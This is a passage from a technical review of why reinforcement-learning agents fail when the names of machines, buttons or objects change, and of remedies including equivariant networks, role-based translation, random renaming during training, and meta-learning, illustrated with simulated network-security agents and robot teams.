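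Low effective rank does not always come with poor performance. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) found that effective rank declined as performance collapsed in an agent learning several Atari games at once. But in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) found value networks that kept learning after their rank collapsed. They trained agents to control simulated bodies, updating the networks up to 16 times per environment step. In a running task, effective rank fell and more than three quarters of the units in the measured layer became dormant (almost inactive), yet the agents' scores kept rising through 60,000 steps. Periodically resetting the value network raised the final score in all six paired runs, so the collapse probably still hurt performance.

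Rank also depends on which states the tester samples. Tommaselli and colleagues compared two network designs for a four-legged robot, using the effective rank of a matrix that describes how small changes in the input affect the robot's actions. Over all states, the two designs had almost equal ranks of 9.77 and 9.85. In one design, however, the rank differed by 1.36 between moments when most feet were off the ground and moments when most were on it. In the other, it differed by only 0.11.

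This matters for a renaming test because an agent stuck in search sees only a few kinds of state, so its features may have low rank even if its encoder works well. The tester should calculate rank on the same recorded states under both sets of names. Subtracting the average feature vector first also helps. Without that step, feature rank would not reveal the collapse in the two-coordinate example, because the encodings use one direction both before and after it.

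Prolonged search therefore can't establish feature collapse, because encodings that have moved away, merged features, weak learning and simple loops can all produce the same profile. Ondřej and colleagues describe three network agents as having "representation collapse", but there is direct evidence of a representation failure only for double DQN, and that evidence shows separation. Nobody has published measurements of the internal features of DQN or Reptile.

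### Replacing one component

Distances show that an encoding changed. To find out whether the change caused the failure, the tester has to replace the encoding and see whether the score recovers.

The simplest replacement is to give the later layers the encoding of the same state under its training names. In the second row of the two-coordinate example, this would turn (1, 3) back into (1, 0), and the agent would retrieve the file. With the double DQN agent, if it has one output unit per action, the tester can check the two ends separately:

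- To test the encoder, let it read the new addresses, but keep each output unit attached to the same machine as in training.
- To test the output layer, let the encoder read the training addresses, but assign the units to the new actions in the program's usual way.

If the agent scores low in only one of these runs, that shows whether the fault is on its input or output side. Ondřej and colleagues do not say how the output units were assigned on the sixth version, so the output layer could still have caused that agent's failure.

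Another option is to train a second agent that receives true roles from the simulator instead of addresses, with everything else the same. If it copes with new names and the original does not, the original was failing to work out roles from what it read. The simulator must reveal a role only after the agent has discovered it, because a label such as "holds the file" at the start of an episode would give away the answer.

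The tester can also freeze the encoder, retrain only the output layer under the new names, and compare the recovery time with the time a fresh output layer needs under the training names. If the score recovers quickly, the encoder still provides useful features. Slow recovery is weaker evidence of this, because an output layer can eventually learn from almost any encoding that keeps states distinct. The text-game agents of Yao and colleagues, for example, learned from random vectors. If the score never recovers, the encoder may have merged states that need different actions.

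### Passing the test by doing the same thing everywhere

All these tests are meant to explain why an agent's behaviour changes with the names, but unchanged behaviour can also be a bad sign. An agent that searches at every step, whatever it sees, has a perfectly stable action profile and no seen-to-unseen drop.

In *Permutation Robustness Is Not Enough*, Thakur and Singhal (2026) found this problem in teams of simulated robots. The robots had to spread out over a set of landmarks, one per robot. A single transformer took all their observations as a list and output an action for each robot. It learned an embedding for each position in the list, so the position worked as an identifier. The actions should be equivariant, meaning that each robot should get the same action when the list is reordered.

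To measure this, Thakur and Singhal reordered the list, ran the network, put its outputs back in the original order and compared them with the outputs for the original list. The equivariance error is

E = ‖P⁻¹ f(PX) − f(X)‖²

where X is the list of inputs, P reorders it, P⁻¹ restores the order, and f gives the network's scores for each robot's actions. They also measured how much the action probabilities shifted and how often a robot's top action changed.

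A network can get a perfect E of 0 by giving every robot the same scores, because reordering the list f(X) = (z, z, z) changes nothing. This holds even if the robots all drive in the same direction. Thakur and Singhal therefore added three measures of action collapse. Action diversity is the number of different actions chosen at a step, divided by the number of robots. The same-action fraction is the share of steps at which all robots choose the same action. The maximum action frequency is the share of all choices that go to the most common action.

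They trained the teams with PPO and, in some versions, added E to the training loss as a weighted penalty. The results for three robots are averages over three training runs, and those for four robots come from a single run. Returns are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

| Robots | Penalty weight | Return | Equivariance error | Top actions changed by reordering | Action diversity | Same-action fraction |
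|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | −34.67 | 0.293 | 49.8% | 0.649 | 18.7% |
| 3 | 0.01 | −41.75 | 0.009 | 19.6% | 0.425 | 73.9% |
| 3 | 0.05 | −34.13 | 0.009 | 11.2% | 0.378 | 87.8% |
| 4 | None | −58.43 | 0.063 | 33.1% | 0.384 | 58.2% |
| 4 | 0.00025 | −64.99 | 0.022 | 36.9% | 0.427 | 29.3% |
| 4 | 0.0005 | −43.12 | 0.025 | 12.1% | 0.297 | 81.1% |
| 4 | 0.001 | −66.65 | 0.008 | 31.0% | 0.367 | 57.5% |
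| 4 | 0.01 | −28.04 | 0.016 | 0% | 0.250 | 100% |
| 4 | 0.05 | −82.00 | 0.004 | 0% | 0.250 | 100% |

With three robots, a penalty weight of 0.01 reduced the equivariance error by about 97%. But all three robots then chose the same action at 74% of steps, up from 19%, and the average return was no better. With a penalty weight of 0.05, adding a reward for choosing different actions lowered the same-action fraction only from 88% to 83%, and the average return was −48.16. Every version with a penalty would look like a clear success if judged by equivariance error alone.

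With four robots, a weight of 0.01 produced complete collapse. The maximum action frequency was 1, meaning that every robot took the same action at every step of the evaluation. Thakur and Singhal write that a weight of 0.0005 gave the best return, but in their table the best return, −28.04, belongs to the collapsed team with a weight of 0.01. The team with a weight of 0.05 also collapsed completely and had the worst return, −82.00. The difference may depend on which action each team settled on, since standing still could be penalised less than driving away from the landmarks. Chance could also account for much of it, because there was only one training run per setting. But a team that doesn't respond to its surroundings can evidently have both a good return and a low equivariance error.

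## Removing names from the agent's inputs, actions and network

An agent can't depend on a name that never affects its calculations. Designers can therefore put a translator around the agent, so that it reads and chooses roles instead of names, or build its neural network so that renaming things changes only the names in its output. Both methods can prevent identifier binding, but neither guarantees a good policy, as the failure of the address-free DQN agents showed.

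### Translating names into roles

The conceptual agent, which won about two thirds of its held-out episodes, is an ordinary Q-learning agent placed between two translators. Ondřej and colleagues wrote fixed rules that turn everything the agent has discovered into a concept, meaning a description without an address:

| What the agent has discovered | Its concept |
|---|---|
| A machine outside the network | external_k |
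| An internal machine under the agent's control | host_k |
| An internal machine not yet under its control | unknown_k |
| A machine with known services | host_k plus a tag for each service |
| A file | The file itself, attached to its machine's concept |
| An internal network | net_k plus the number of machines known in it |
| A blocked connection | The concepts of the two machines |

Q-learning then runs as usual on these descriptions. Suppose the agent learns under one set of addresses that gaining access to an uncontrolled machine with remote login is worth 60. When the same situation comes up under new addresses, it has the same key in the table, so the agent finds the value of 60 at once.

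The agent's choice is also a concept, but the simulator accepts only concrete addresses. The second translator therefore grounds the concept by picking a matching machine from those the agent knows. When it picks the machine an action starts from, it considers only machines the agent controls.

This translation leaves some names unchanged. Files and services keep their identifiers, which did no harm in a study that changed only addresses, but renaming the files would give the agent unfamiliar table keys. The number k may also identify machines, but Ondřej and colleagues don't explain how the agent assigns it. If k counts machines in some order, it is an identifier, and a machine called host_0 under one set of addresses could become host_1 under another. If k doesn't distinguish machines, several of them can share a concept. Ondřej and colleagues list this as a limitation of the agent, and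 say that grounding then typically picks one of the matching machines at random.

### The cost of an ambiguous role

Suppose three machines share a concept and only one of them holds the file. A random pick is right with probability 1/3, so the agent needs three tries on average. It fails six times in a row with probability (2/3)⁶, or about 9%. An agent that never tried the same machine twice would need one, two or three tries with equal probability, an average of two. With n matching machines, the average is n tries for the agent that picks at random and (n + 1)/2 for the one that never repeats a machine.

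If the agent can't see any difference between the three machines, the best possible average is two tries, so random grounding wastes one try on average. The waste is larger if the machines differ visibly but the concept leaves out the difference, because an agent that used that detail might need only one try.

Ambiguity also affects what the agent learns. Suppose retrieving from ash gives a reward of 100, retrieving from elm or fir gives −10, and all three share a concept. The table has a single entry for them, which settles near their average, (100 − 10 − 10)/3 ≈ 27. Any other action worth 30 then looks better, even if a visible detail would have identified ash. This can't happen with an MDP homomorphism, because it never merges actions with different optimal values.

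Ondřej and colleagues also gave the agent rules that discard unpromising actions. The agent doesn't use connections it knows are blocked, look for services it has already found, try to gain access to a machine it already controls, or retrieve the same file twice. It also doesn't repeat a combination of source concept, target concept and action type. Such rules can account for much of an agent's success, as the invented three-stage task showed.

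The rule against repetition can also conflict with random grounding. If the first pick among three matching machines is wrong and the concepts stay the same, the rule blocks the other two machines as well. Giving each machine its own number would solve this but bring back an identifier.

The rewards also help the agent. Besides the bonus for winning and the penalty for running out of time, it loses 1 point for an ordinary step and 100 for any action that leaves the state unchanged. This discourages the kind of loop a frozen DQN agent can get stuck in. Training still took 331,000 episodes. One likely reason is that with a table, as with the hashed states in the text games, nothing learned in one situation carries over to similar ones.

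### Networks that treat all things alike

A neural network can share what it learns between similar states, and designers can make it ignore names without writing concepts by hand. Each row of the network's input describes one thing, using features such as whether the agent controls it and which services it offers. The rows must not contain names, and their order must not matter. If the rows still include a one-hot code for each name, the network can memorise names even if it handles reordering perfectly.

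Zhou and colleagues describe a simple design called Deep Sets. It applies the same small network φ to every row, adds up the results, and passes the sum to a second network ρ:

f(x₁, …, x_N) = ρ(φ(x₁) + … + φ(x_N))

Summing the rows in any order gives the same output, and the design accepts any number of things. But the rows are combined only in the sum, which makes relations between things harder to learn. Self-attention, the main operation in a transformer, updates each row with information from the others before the sum.

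An attention layer computes three vectors from each row xᵢ: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It uses the same weights for every row. The new features of row i are

hᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ · kₗ)

so a row takes more from those rows whose keys match its query. Now reorder the list, and let σ(i) be the old position of the row that is now in position i. Its query, key and value move with it. The weight between the rows now at i and j is therefore the old weight between σ(i) and σ(j), because the sum in the denominator has the same terms in a different order. This gives

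h′ᵢ = Σⱼ w_σ(i)σ(j) v_σ(j) = Σₘ w_σ(i)m vₘ = h_σ(i)

where the middle step works because σ(j) passes through every old position exactly once. The outputs move with the rows, so the layer is equivariant. Stacking several such layers preserves the property, and adding up the final outputs gives an invariant result.

For example, suppose each machine has one feature, which is 1 if the file is visibly there and 0 otherwise, and all the weights are 1. With the file on ash, the list (ash, elm) has features (1, 0) and the layer outputs about (0.73, 0.50). The list (elm, ash) gives (0.50, 0.73), so ash gets 0.73 in either order.

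Position codes, like those in the robot-team transformer of Thakur and Singhal, break this property, so Zhou and colleagues leave them out.

In a message-passing neural network, each node in a graph receives information only from its neighbours. Nyberg and Johnson (2024), in *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response*, used one to defend a simulated computer network, with machines as nodes and connections as links. In each round, the neural network takes the largest value of each feature among the messages from a machine's neighbours and uses the result to update that machine's features. The maximum doesn't depend on the order of the neighbours, so the neural network is also equivariant, provided that the links are reordered along with the machines.

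After four rounds, a machine's features can reflect what is happening up to four links away. But with more rounds, the features of all the machines may become alike, a problem called over-smoothing.

### Scoring actions without fixed output units

An output layer with a separate unit for each concrete action can reintroduce names, even if the encoder before it is equivariant. By Ondřej and colleagues' count, their scenario would need 1,034 such units.

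The alternative is to apply one scoring function to the features of each thing. Nyberg and Johnson have their agent choose a machine v first and then a command c for it:

π(v, c) = π₁(v) × π₂(c | v)

To get π₁, the neural network computes one score for each machine and converts the scores into probabilities. With scores of 2 for ash and 0 for elm, the agent chooses ash with probability e² / (e² + 1), or about 88%. If a third machine joins the computer network, the same function scores it too, so the neural network needs no new unit. After the agent chooses a machine, the neural network computes π₂ from that machine's features.

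A value-based agent can estimate a Q-value for each combination of machine and command in the same way. Actions that involve two machines need a score for each ordered pair, and eleven machines make up to 121 pairs.

### What happens when the inputs are shuffled

*The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer* (Tang and Ha, 2021) was an early test of this idea in reinforcement learning. Its agent had to swing up a pole attached to a moving cart and keep it balanced. The agent received five numbers, including the cart's position and the pole's speed, and sent each to a separate copy of the same small network. An attention layer with fixed queries combined the results. Reordering the inputs reorders the keys and values together and doesn't change the queries, so the layer's output stays the same.

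Tang and Ha trained the invariant agent with its inputs in a fixed order and then shuffled them. Over 1,000 test episodes, its average score was 472 before the shuffle and 471 after it. An ordinary network's score fell from 593 to 38. With five extra inputs of pure noise, the invariant agent still scored 461.

The agent's inputs have no labels, so it has to work out which number is the pole's angle and which is the cart's speed from how each number changes over time and responds to the agent's last action. Tang and Ha attribute its lower score on unshuffled inputs to the steps this takes at the start of each episode. A network agent also has to work out the roles of unfamiliar machines from their behaviour.

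*Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, October 2026) reports a larger test on Atari games. The agents received a list of the objects on the screen, with each object's type, position and speed. Shuffling the list after training had almost no effect on the transformer agents, while agents with a fixed input slot for each object lost 85–93% of their score.

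The transformer was resistant to shuffling, but it played the original games worse than the fixed-slot agent. It scored 0.54 and the fixed-slot agent scored 0.62, on a scale where 1 is human performance. Both received positions as screen coordinates, so the transformer still had to learn the same response separately for different parts of the screen.

### Defending networks of different sizes

Several groups have used equivariant designs for network defence, mainly because a neural network with fixed inputs and outputs can't run when machines join or leave. Their experiments changed the size or layout of the computer network, not just the names, so they are harder than a renaming test and their results are harder to interpret.

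Nyberg and Johnson trained message-passing agents on a network of 13 machines and tested them, without further training, on networks of 10 to 16. For comparison, they trained a separate ordinary fixed-vector agent for each size. The table shows the share of episodes with no penalty, in which the defender kept the attacker out entirely. It includes only the message-passing agent with the highest overall share.

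| Machines | Message-passing agent, trained only on 13 | Fixed-vector agent, retrained for each size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89% | 100% |
| 11 | 34% | 0% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% |
| 13 | 34% | 50% |
| 14 | 44% | 77% |
| 15 | 4% | 0% |
| 16 | 10% | 49% |
| Average | 31% | 39% |

The retrained agents did better overall and had a smaller total penalty. Nyberg and Johnson describe this as a trade-off between specialisation and generalisation. But the fixed-vector agent also did better on the network of 13, where the message-passing agent had trained, so transfer doesn't explain some of the gap. The message-passing design may be harder to train or may receive less information. Its results also depended heavily on the number of rounds, with 2% of episodes penalty-free after two rounds, 18% after three and 31% after four.

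Retraining took little time here because each fixed-vector agent trained in about 4 minutes. Training all seven took less time than training one message-passing agent, which took about 40 minutes. The message-passing agent would compare more favourably in a network that changes every day.

*An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (Sandoval, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result in the same scenario. Its agent performed about as well across network sizes as agents trained for each one, as long as the arrangement of subnets stayed the same. The agent used attention to weight the messages from neighbouring machines, and its observations included details such as open ports. Nyberg and Johnson's agent saw only each machine's recent activity and the attacker's level of access to it. The richer description may explain part of the difference, although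 the two studies' scores aren't directly comparable.

Isaac Symes Thompson, who co-authored the paper by Sandoval and colleagues, had earlier worked on an agent that treats the network as a set of entities rather than a graph. According to the survey of related work by Ondřej and colleagues, this agent processed the entities with a transformer, trained on a new network layout in every episode, and did better than an ordinary neural network.

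In *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, Dudman and Bull (2025) combined both kinds of repair. Their system, TERLA, uses a graph network to compress the observed state into 70 numbers, whatever the size of the computer network. The agent then chooses among five actions defined by role, such as "re-image the most compromised host". They tested it in a scenario with five defenders, each responsible for a different part of a network.

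| Defender | Share of the undefended penalty avoided |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 23% |
| Ordinary PPO agents, one per part | 58% |
| TERLA agents, one per part | 58% |
| One TERLA agent, used in all five parts | 69% |

The single agent probably did better because it learned from all five parts at once, which a fixed-size network could not do. Dudman and Bull also changed the agents' training rewards and how the agents handle actions that take several steps. Ordinary PPO agents with the same two changes avoided only 5% of the penalty, so those changes don't explain the result on their own. No experiment separated the effect of the graph network from that of the role-based actions, so either could be responsible for most of the benefit.

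TERLA grounds an action by choosing the first machine in the list that fits the description. Its choice can therefore depend on how the program sorts the list, and a greedy agent can get stuck on a wrong first match. Random grounding would avoid this problem.

### Telling identical things apart

If two machines, such as ash and elm, have the same features and the same links, swapping them leaves the input unchanged, so an equivariant network must give them equal scores. This is fine when either machine will do, but it's a problem when the agent has to remember which one it tried or work out how the machines are connected.

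Six machines with the same features, each linked to two others, could form one ring of six or two separate triangles. A message-passing network can't tell the two layouts apart, because every machine receives the same messages in both. If one machine is marked as "under my control", information about the mark reaches all the other machines in the ring within three rounds, but in the triangles it never reaches the three machines in the other group. This temporary mark is enough to tell the layouts apart, whatever the machine is called. A note that the agent has already searched a machine in this episode can serve the same purpose.

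The Symbol-Invariant Transformer, which Işık and Li (2026) present in *Names Don't Matter*, applies such a mark to every name in turn. It makes one copy of the input, called a stream, for each name. In that stream, the chosen name becomes a standard marker for "this one", and every other name becomes a marker for "another one". Take the input "ash links to elm, and elm holds the file":

- In the stream for ash, it becomes "this one links to another one, and another one holds the file".
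- In the stream for elm, it becomes "another one links to this one, and this one holds the file".

The stream for ash doesn't show whether the machine that ash links to has the file, because the stream would be the same if fir had it. The stream for elm does show this, so the network also has to pass information between streams. It averages the streams into a shared version of the input, except that wherever a name stood, it uses the features from that name's own stream. If the output needs a name, each name's score comes from its own stream.

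All streams use the same weights, so renaming the input only changes which name belongs to which stream. Işık and Li prove that this renames the output in the same way: M(f(x)) = f(M(x)), where M is the network, x is the input and f swaps interchangeable names.

One of Işık and Li's tests resembles training with fixed names. The task was to find true or false values for variables that make a logical formula true. They renamed the variables in the training data so that the variables always first appeared in the same order in the solutions. An ordinary transformer trained on this data solved only 42% of normal test formulas, compared with 96% after normal training. The Symbol-Invariant Transformer solved 98% after training on the renamed data.

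Removing the exchange between streams lowered accuracy from 95% to 72% on a harder set of formulas, which had up to ten variables instead of the five seen in training.

Işık and Li tested the design on copying sequences and on two kinds of logic problem, but not as a reinforcement-learning policy. It can't output an interchangeable name that doesn't occur in its input, but this would matter little for a network agent, which can act only on machines it has already discovered. The computing resources it needs could be a bigger obstacle, because they grow with the number of names. Going from five variables to ten raised memory use from 1.9 to 3.9 GB in one of the tests. The design might handle the eleven machines in the simulated office network, but probably not hundreds.

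A less demanding method is to give each thing an arbitrary code and keep its role separate. *MAWAM* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this for teams of robot arms that learned from demonstrations instead of rewards. Each robot had a code from a set whose members are all equally far apart, and the assignment changed at random during training. A separate input gave each robot's role in the task.

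In a simulated task where one arm holds a lid open while another puts food in the pot, the team succeeded in 78% of 100 trials. Success fell to 43% when each robot always had the same code, to 22% with a learned code for each fixed position in the team, and to zero when all robots had the same role. The codes made far less difference in other tasks. In one with four arms and a camera, all three versions succeeded in 95–97% of trials.

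### What removing names throws away

Ondřej and colleagues' concepts record how many machines the agent knows in each subnet, but not which ones. The translation therefore discards the hint that address prefixes give about which machines can reach each other, so the agent has to find out by trying.

Designers can often keep such a clue by turning it into a relation. "Ash and elm share a subnet" stays true under any cosmetic renaming, so a graph can link the two even if the agent's network never receives an address.

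Derstroff and colleagues made a similar change in their Atari experiments, replacing each object's position on the screen with its position relative to the player's character. The transformer's score rose from 0.54 to 1.10, and the fixed-slot agent's from 0.62 to 0.77. When they shifted the whole scene after training, the transformer with screen coordinates lost half its score, while the one with relative coordinates lost about 1%.

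The benefit depended on the reference point. In a game of tag, the agent caught its target 22.4 times per episode when positions were measured from the player, 1.4 times when they were measured from a fixed landmark, and 1.8 times with ordinary coordinates. Positions measured from a landmark also stay the same when the whole scene shifts, so that property can't have been the main reason for the higher score with positions measured from the player.

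Names also carry some information that nobody put there deliberately, which makes it harder to replace. The fixed-vector agents in the defence scenario receive no list of operating systems, but each machine always has the same place in the vector, so an agent can learn from experience that a certain command fails on the machine in the fourth place. Nyberg and Johnson point out that a graph removes this clue, so they left out the commands whose success depends on such hidden facts, as well as the machine where the attacker starts, on which the defender's commands always fail.

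They considered two ways of putting the information back. A unique label on each machine would let the agent tell them all apart, but what it learned would apply only to those machines. A label for the type of machine would carry over to other networks, but someone would have to decide which types to distinguish.

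## Training on many sets of names and adapting to new ones

Designers can stop an agent from depending on names without removing them. They can change the names so often during training that memorising them brings no reward, or let the agent learn what new names mean when it meets them. Random renaming can be enough if the agent can see what each thing does. Otherwise, the agent can't know from training alone which new name to choose, so it has to find out by reading or experimenting.

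### New names in every episode

The earlier calculation with ash and elm shows how random renaming works. The agent's estimate was b, plus u if the file was visibly on the machine, plus v if the machine's name was ash. When the file was always on ash, the agent gave the name half the weight. If the names instead swap at random, elm holds the file in half the episodes. Elm is worth −10 without the file, so b = −10, and 100 with it, so u = 110. Ash without the file is also worth −10, so v = 0. No other values fit, so the agent's estimate does not depend on the name.

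A value-based agent can get the same benefit from its replay buffer, even if the simulator never renames anything. Suppose action a led from s to s′ with reward r. For any cosmetic renaming g, action ga would have led from gs to gs′ with the same reward, so the program can apply a random renaming to each stored step before the agent learns from it. If the agent has memory, the program must apply the same g throughout an episode.

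The program must rename the action as well as the states. In *Structuring Value Representations via Geometric Coherence in Markov Decision Processes*, Zhang, Fang and Lan (2026) point out that popular image-augmentation methods often alter observations but not actions, which can train a network to be invariant when it should be equivariant.

### Five assignments or millions

An agent trained on five fixed assignments of names can score perfectly by storing a separate plan for each, because it can tell from the names which assignment is in use. This shortcut is easier to learn when the agent trains on the assignments one after another, as several of Ondřej and colleagues' agents did, because each name keeps its role for a whole training stage.

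There are 11! = 39,916,800 ways to assign eleven names to eleven machines. If an agent trained for 5,000 episodes with a random assignment in each, it would see about 0.3 repeats on average, so it could hardly learn a separate plan for each assignment. Even if each subnet's members had to stay together, there would still be 28,800 possible assignments, and each would come up on average about once in 28,800 episodes.

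Shuffling the same eleven names prepares an agent for permuted names but not for fresh ones. With one-hot encoding, the input weights for all other names stay untrained. The error bound of Boix-Adserà and colleagues reflects this difference, because one part of it can shrink no faster than √p, where p is the share of examples that contain the most common name. If every state description lists all eleven machines, shuffling leaves p at 1 and this part doesn't shrink. Drawing eleven names from a pool of 1,100 lowers p to 0.01, so this part could shrink to a tenth of its original size. Five assignments with no names in common lower p only to 0.2, so it could shrink only to about 45%.

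Random renaming also doesn't guarantee that an agent can handle kinds of names it never saw in training. If every training name is an address starting with 10, two policies that act the same on those addresses earn the same reward, however long training lasts, even if they act differently on a name like "db-server". The agent can also learn to rely on patterns in how the names are generated, such as the address endings that NetSecGame's built-in remapping preserves.

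More varied training doesn't ensure that an agent finds the general rule. In *Minimal Neural Network Models for Permutation Invariant Agents*, Pedersen and Risi (2022) argue that an ordinary network might have to train on every possible order of its inputs, because it can't interpolate between orders, just as it can't between names. This is probably too pessimistic as a claim about all architectures, given what Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved about transformers. It is still a good reason to test agents on held-out name assignments after training them on random ones.

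### Tasks in which the agent has to work out the names

Zhong, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette built *RTFM* (2020), short for "Read to Fight Monsters", a game in which memorising what names mean is of little use. The agent gets a goal, such as defeating a certain team, and a document that explains which monsters belong to which team and which kinds of item defeat which kinds of monster. The program reassigns these relations between games and writes a matching document, so a monster that was a target in one game may be a distraction in the next. To win, the agent has to combine the goal, the document and what it sees to pick up the right item and attack the right monster. Zhong and colleagues' network, which combined all three, could play games with relations it had not met in training. *RTFM* permutes the meanings of names without changing their spelling, and the document explains the new meanings.

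The button-permutation task of Zhang and colleagues has no such explanation. The agent sees images of a small grid world and has six buttons. At the start of every episode, the program draws one of the 6! = 720 ways of assigning functions to buttons. The agent must then carry out the same sequence of functions in every episode, using whichever buttons currently perform them.

Their method adds two modules to a value-based agent. The symmetry module learns pairs of transformations, in which one transforms the network's features and the other relabels the actions. It penalises differences between the original Q-values and the relabelled ones. The order module ranks states by value and removes contradictions from the ranking. They compare the method with two established ones, Rainbow and DrQ-v2.

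| Agent | Final return | Steps to reach a set score |
|---|---|---|
| Both modules | 3.70 | 869 |
| Order module only | 2.78 | 1,121 |
| Symmetry module only | 2.21 | 1,021 |
| No relabelling of actions | 2.01 | 1,273 |
| Rainbow | 1.60 | 910 |
| DrQ-v2 | −5.40 | 1,999 |

The version that transformed features without relabelling actions had a lower final return than the version with no symmetry module. This fits the argument that invariance is the wrong goal when action names change. But the symmetry module alone also had a lower final return than the order module alone, in a task designed to test action relabelling.

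There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Most of the final returns have a reported uncertainty of zero or nearly zero, which is surprising for separate training runs in a randomised task. Zhang and colleagues also draw training and evaluation episodes from the same 720 permutations, so the task measures learning under constant renaming, not transfer to held-out permutations. They don't explain whether the images reveal what each button does. If the images don't, an agent without memory can't tell which permutation is in use.

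### How MAML and Reptile adapt

MAML, the meta-learning method that Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in 2017, searches for starting weights from which a few learning steps work well. Let Lᵢ be the loss on task i, such as the negative of the average return. From the starting weights θ, the agent takes a step on a first batch of episodes, called the support set:

θᵢ = θ − α ∇Lᵢ(θ)

It then plays a second batch, the query set, with the adapted weights θᵢ. MAML uses the loss on the query sets to improve the starting weights:

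θ ← θ − β ∇ Σ Lᵢ(θᵢ)

The sum is over tasks, and the gradient is with respect to θ. Because θᵢ depends on θ, the chain rule introduces second derivatives of the loss, which take a lot of computation.

Reptile, which Nichol, Achiam and Schulman introduced in 2018, avoids them. The agent takes several ordinary learning steps on a task, ending at weights φᵢ, and moves the starting weights part of the way there:

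θ ← θ + ε (φᵢ − θ)

An invented example shows how MAML and Reptile can find different starting points. Let θ be a single number. Task A has loss ½θ² and task B has loss 1.5(θ − 1)², so their best values are 0 and 1. With α = 0.3, one learning step removes 30% of the distance to the best value in task A and 90% in task B. MAML settles at about 0.06, close to A's best value, because a single step covers most of the distance to B's. Reptile with one step settles at 0.75, the same value as ordinary training on both tasks together. After one step of adaptation, the total loss is about 0.014 from MAML's starting point and 0.139 from Reptile's. With three steps, Reptile settles at about 0.60.

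### The network agents' practice episodes

Ondřej and colleagues trained their MAML agent for 500 rounds, or 100,000 episodes in total. In each round, the agent played 40 episodes on each of the five training tasks, with 30 split across three adaptation steps and 10 used for the query set. On the held-out network, it played 150 practice episodes, also split across three adaptation steps, and then 350 scored episodes without further learning.

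During training, MAML's win rate in evaluations rose from 10–15% to 35–42%, while Reptile's showed no lasting improvement. Ondřej and colleagues conclude that Reptile's simpler updates were not enough in this setting.

Rare rewards may partly explain Reptile's failure. An agent that wins 6% of its episodes, like the random agent, has a 54% chance of winning none of the ten episodes in a training step (0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.54). Losing episodes have nearly equal returns, so such a batch gives little information about which actions were better. Both methods have this problem, but MAML checks the adapted weights on new episodes before it changes the starting weights, whereas Reptile moves the starting weights directly towards the weights that the noisy steps produced. This explanation is untested. Trying larger batches and a range of values for ε would help to show whether the failure comes from Reptile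 itself or from its settings.

It is also unclear what MAML adapted to. Its input features contain no addresses, so a change of addresses alone gives it nothing new to learn. Its 40% win rate on the held-out network is within the range it reached late in training. The practice may have made it better at the task, or helped it with some other difference between the networks.

Besides MAML's score without practice, three comparisons would make the result easier to interpret:

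- MAML after 150 practice episodes on a training network would show whether the new network was harder for it.
- An ordinary agent that continues learning for 150 episodes would show whether meta-learning was necessary.
- An untrained agent that learns for 150 episodes would show how much the earlier training contributed.

Comparing an adaptive agent with a frozen one is fair only if the practice episodes count too. Suppose the adaptive agent wins 10% of its 150 practice episodes and 40% of the 350 scored episodes that follow, while the frozen agent wins 30% throughout. The adaptive agent leads by ten percentage points in the scored episodes, but over all 500 episodes it wins 155 and the frozen agent wins 150. If the task ended before the 450th episode, the frozen agent would have won more.

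### Learning new names without changing weights

An agent can also adapt by using its memory, with its weights frozen. *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Kirsch, Flennerhag and colleagues, 2021) compares two such agents. Both receive their last action and reward as inputs and keep their memory between episodes, so they can learn from experience.

The baseline is an ordinary recurrent network, which has separate weights for each input and action. If the first of two options usually gives more reward in training, this network can learn to pick the first option regardless of the rewards it receives. The symmetric agent has a small recurrent network for every pair of input and action. These networks share the same weights but have separate memories, which start at random. The shared weights don't distinguish one input or action from another, so the agent has to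 learn from experience which is which.

Kirsch and colleagues trained the agents separately on three classic control tasks: CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) and MountainCar (driving a weak car up a hill). With the observations and actions in their original order, the two agents did about equally well. When the researchers shuffled them, the symmetric agent kept its performance and the baseline failed. These results are averages over three training runs, with 100 test runs for each.

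In another test, the agents received a reward of 1 for collecting a heart and −1 for hitting a trap. The baseline went straight for the hearts, while the symmetric agent started with a reward near zero and learned to do better. After the two rewards were swapped, the baseline kept collecting hearts and lost points, but the symmetric agent learned to collect the traps. The symmetric agent is therefore more flexible, but it earns less reward early on, even when nothing has changed. It can also need much more computation, 256 times as much if it has as many small networks as the baseline has weights.

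Pedersen and Risi built a simpler agent that identifies its inputs but doesn't learn from rewards. Each input goes to a copy of the same small recurrent network, and the agent averages the results before choosing an action. They trained it with the inputs in a fixed order, then shuffled them. Higher scores are better in all three tasks.

| Task | Agent | New order every episode | New order every 5 steps |
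|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Shared input networks | 485 | 482 |
| CartPole | Ordinary recurrent network | 173 | 23 |
| Acrobot | Shared input networks | −109 | −105 |
| Acrobot | Ordinary recurrent network | −396 | −280 |
| MountainCar | Shared input networks | −100 | −108 |
| MountainCar | Ordinary recurrent network | −149 | −193 |

Shuffled actions were harder for the agent to handle. A version with shared output networks could handle a random order of actions in CartPole if the order stayed fixed throughout the episode, but it did worse the more often the order changed. After each change, the agent has to guess its next action. One guess is enough to identify both actions when there are only two and they are opposites, but a task with many actions may need many guesses.

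### In-context reinforcement learning

Transformers can adapt in a similar way by reading a record of their own actions and rewards, which researchers call in-context reinforcement learning. One method, Algorithm Distillation, trains a transformer to imitate another agent's learning histories across many tasks. In a new task, the transformer improves as its own history grows.

Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues (2023) found in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces* that this ability didn't extend to new action names. In their grid world, each of the 125 actions is a sequence of three moves, with five options for each move. They trained the transformer on 50 of these actions and tested it on goals it had not seen. It did well with the original action labels, but worse when they permuted the labels or replaced the actions with 50 new ones. Randomly renaming actions during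 training, by adding permuted action sets to the data, didn't help, apparently because each of the transformer's output units stood for a fixed action.

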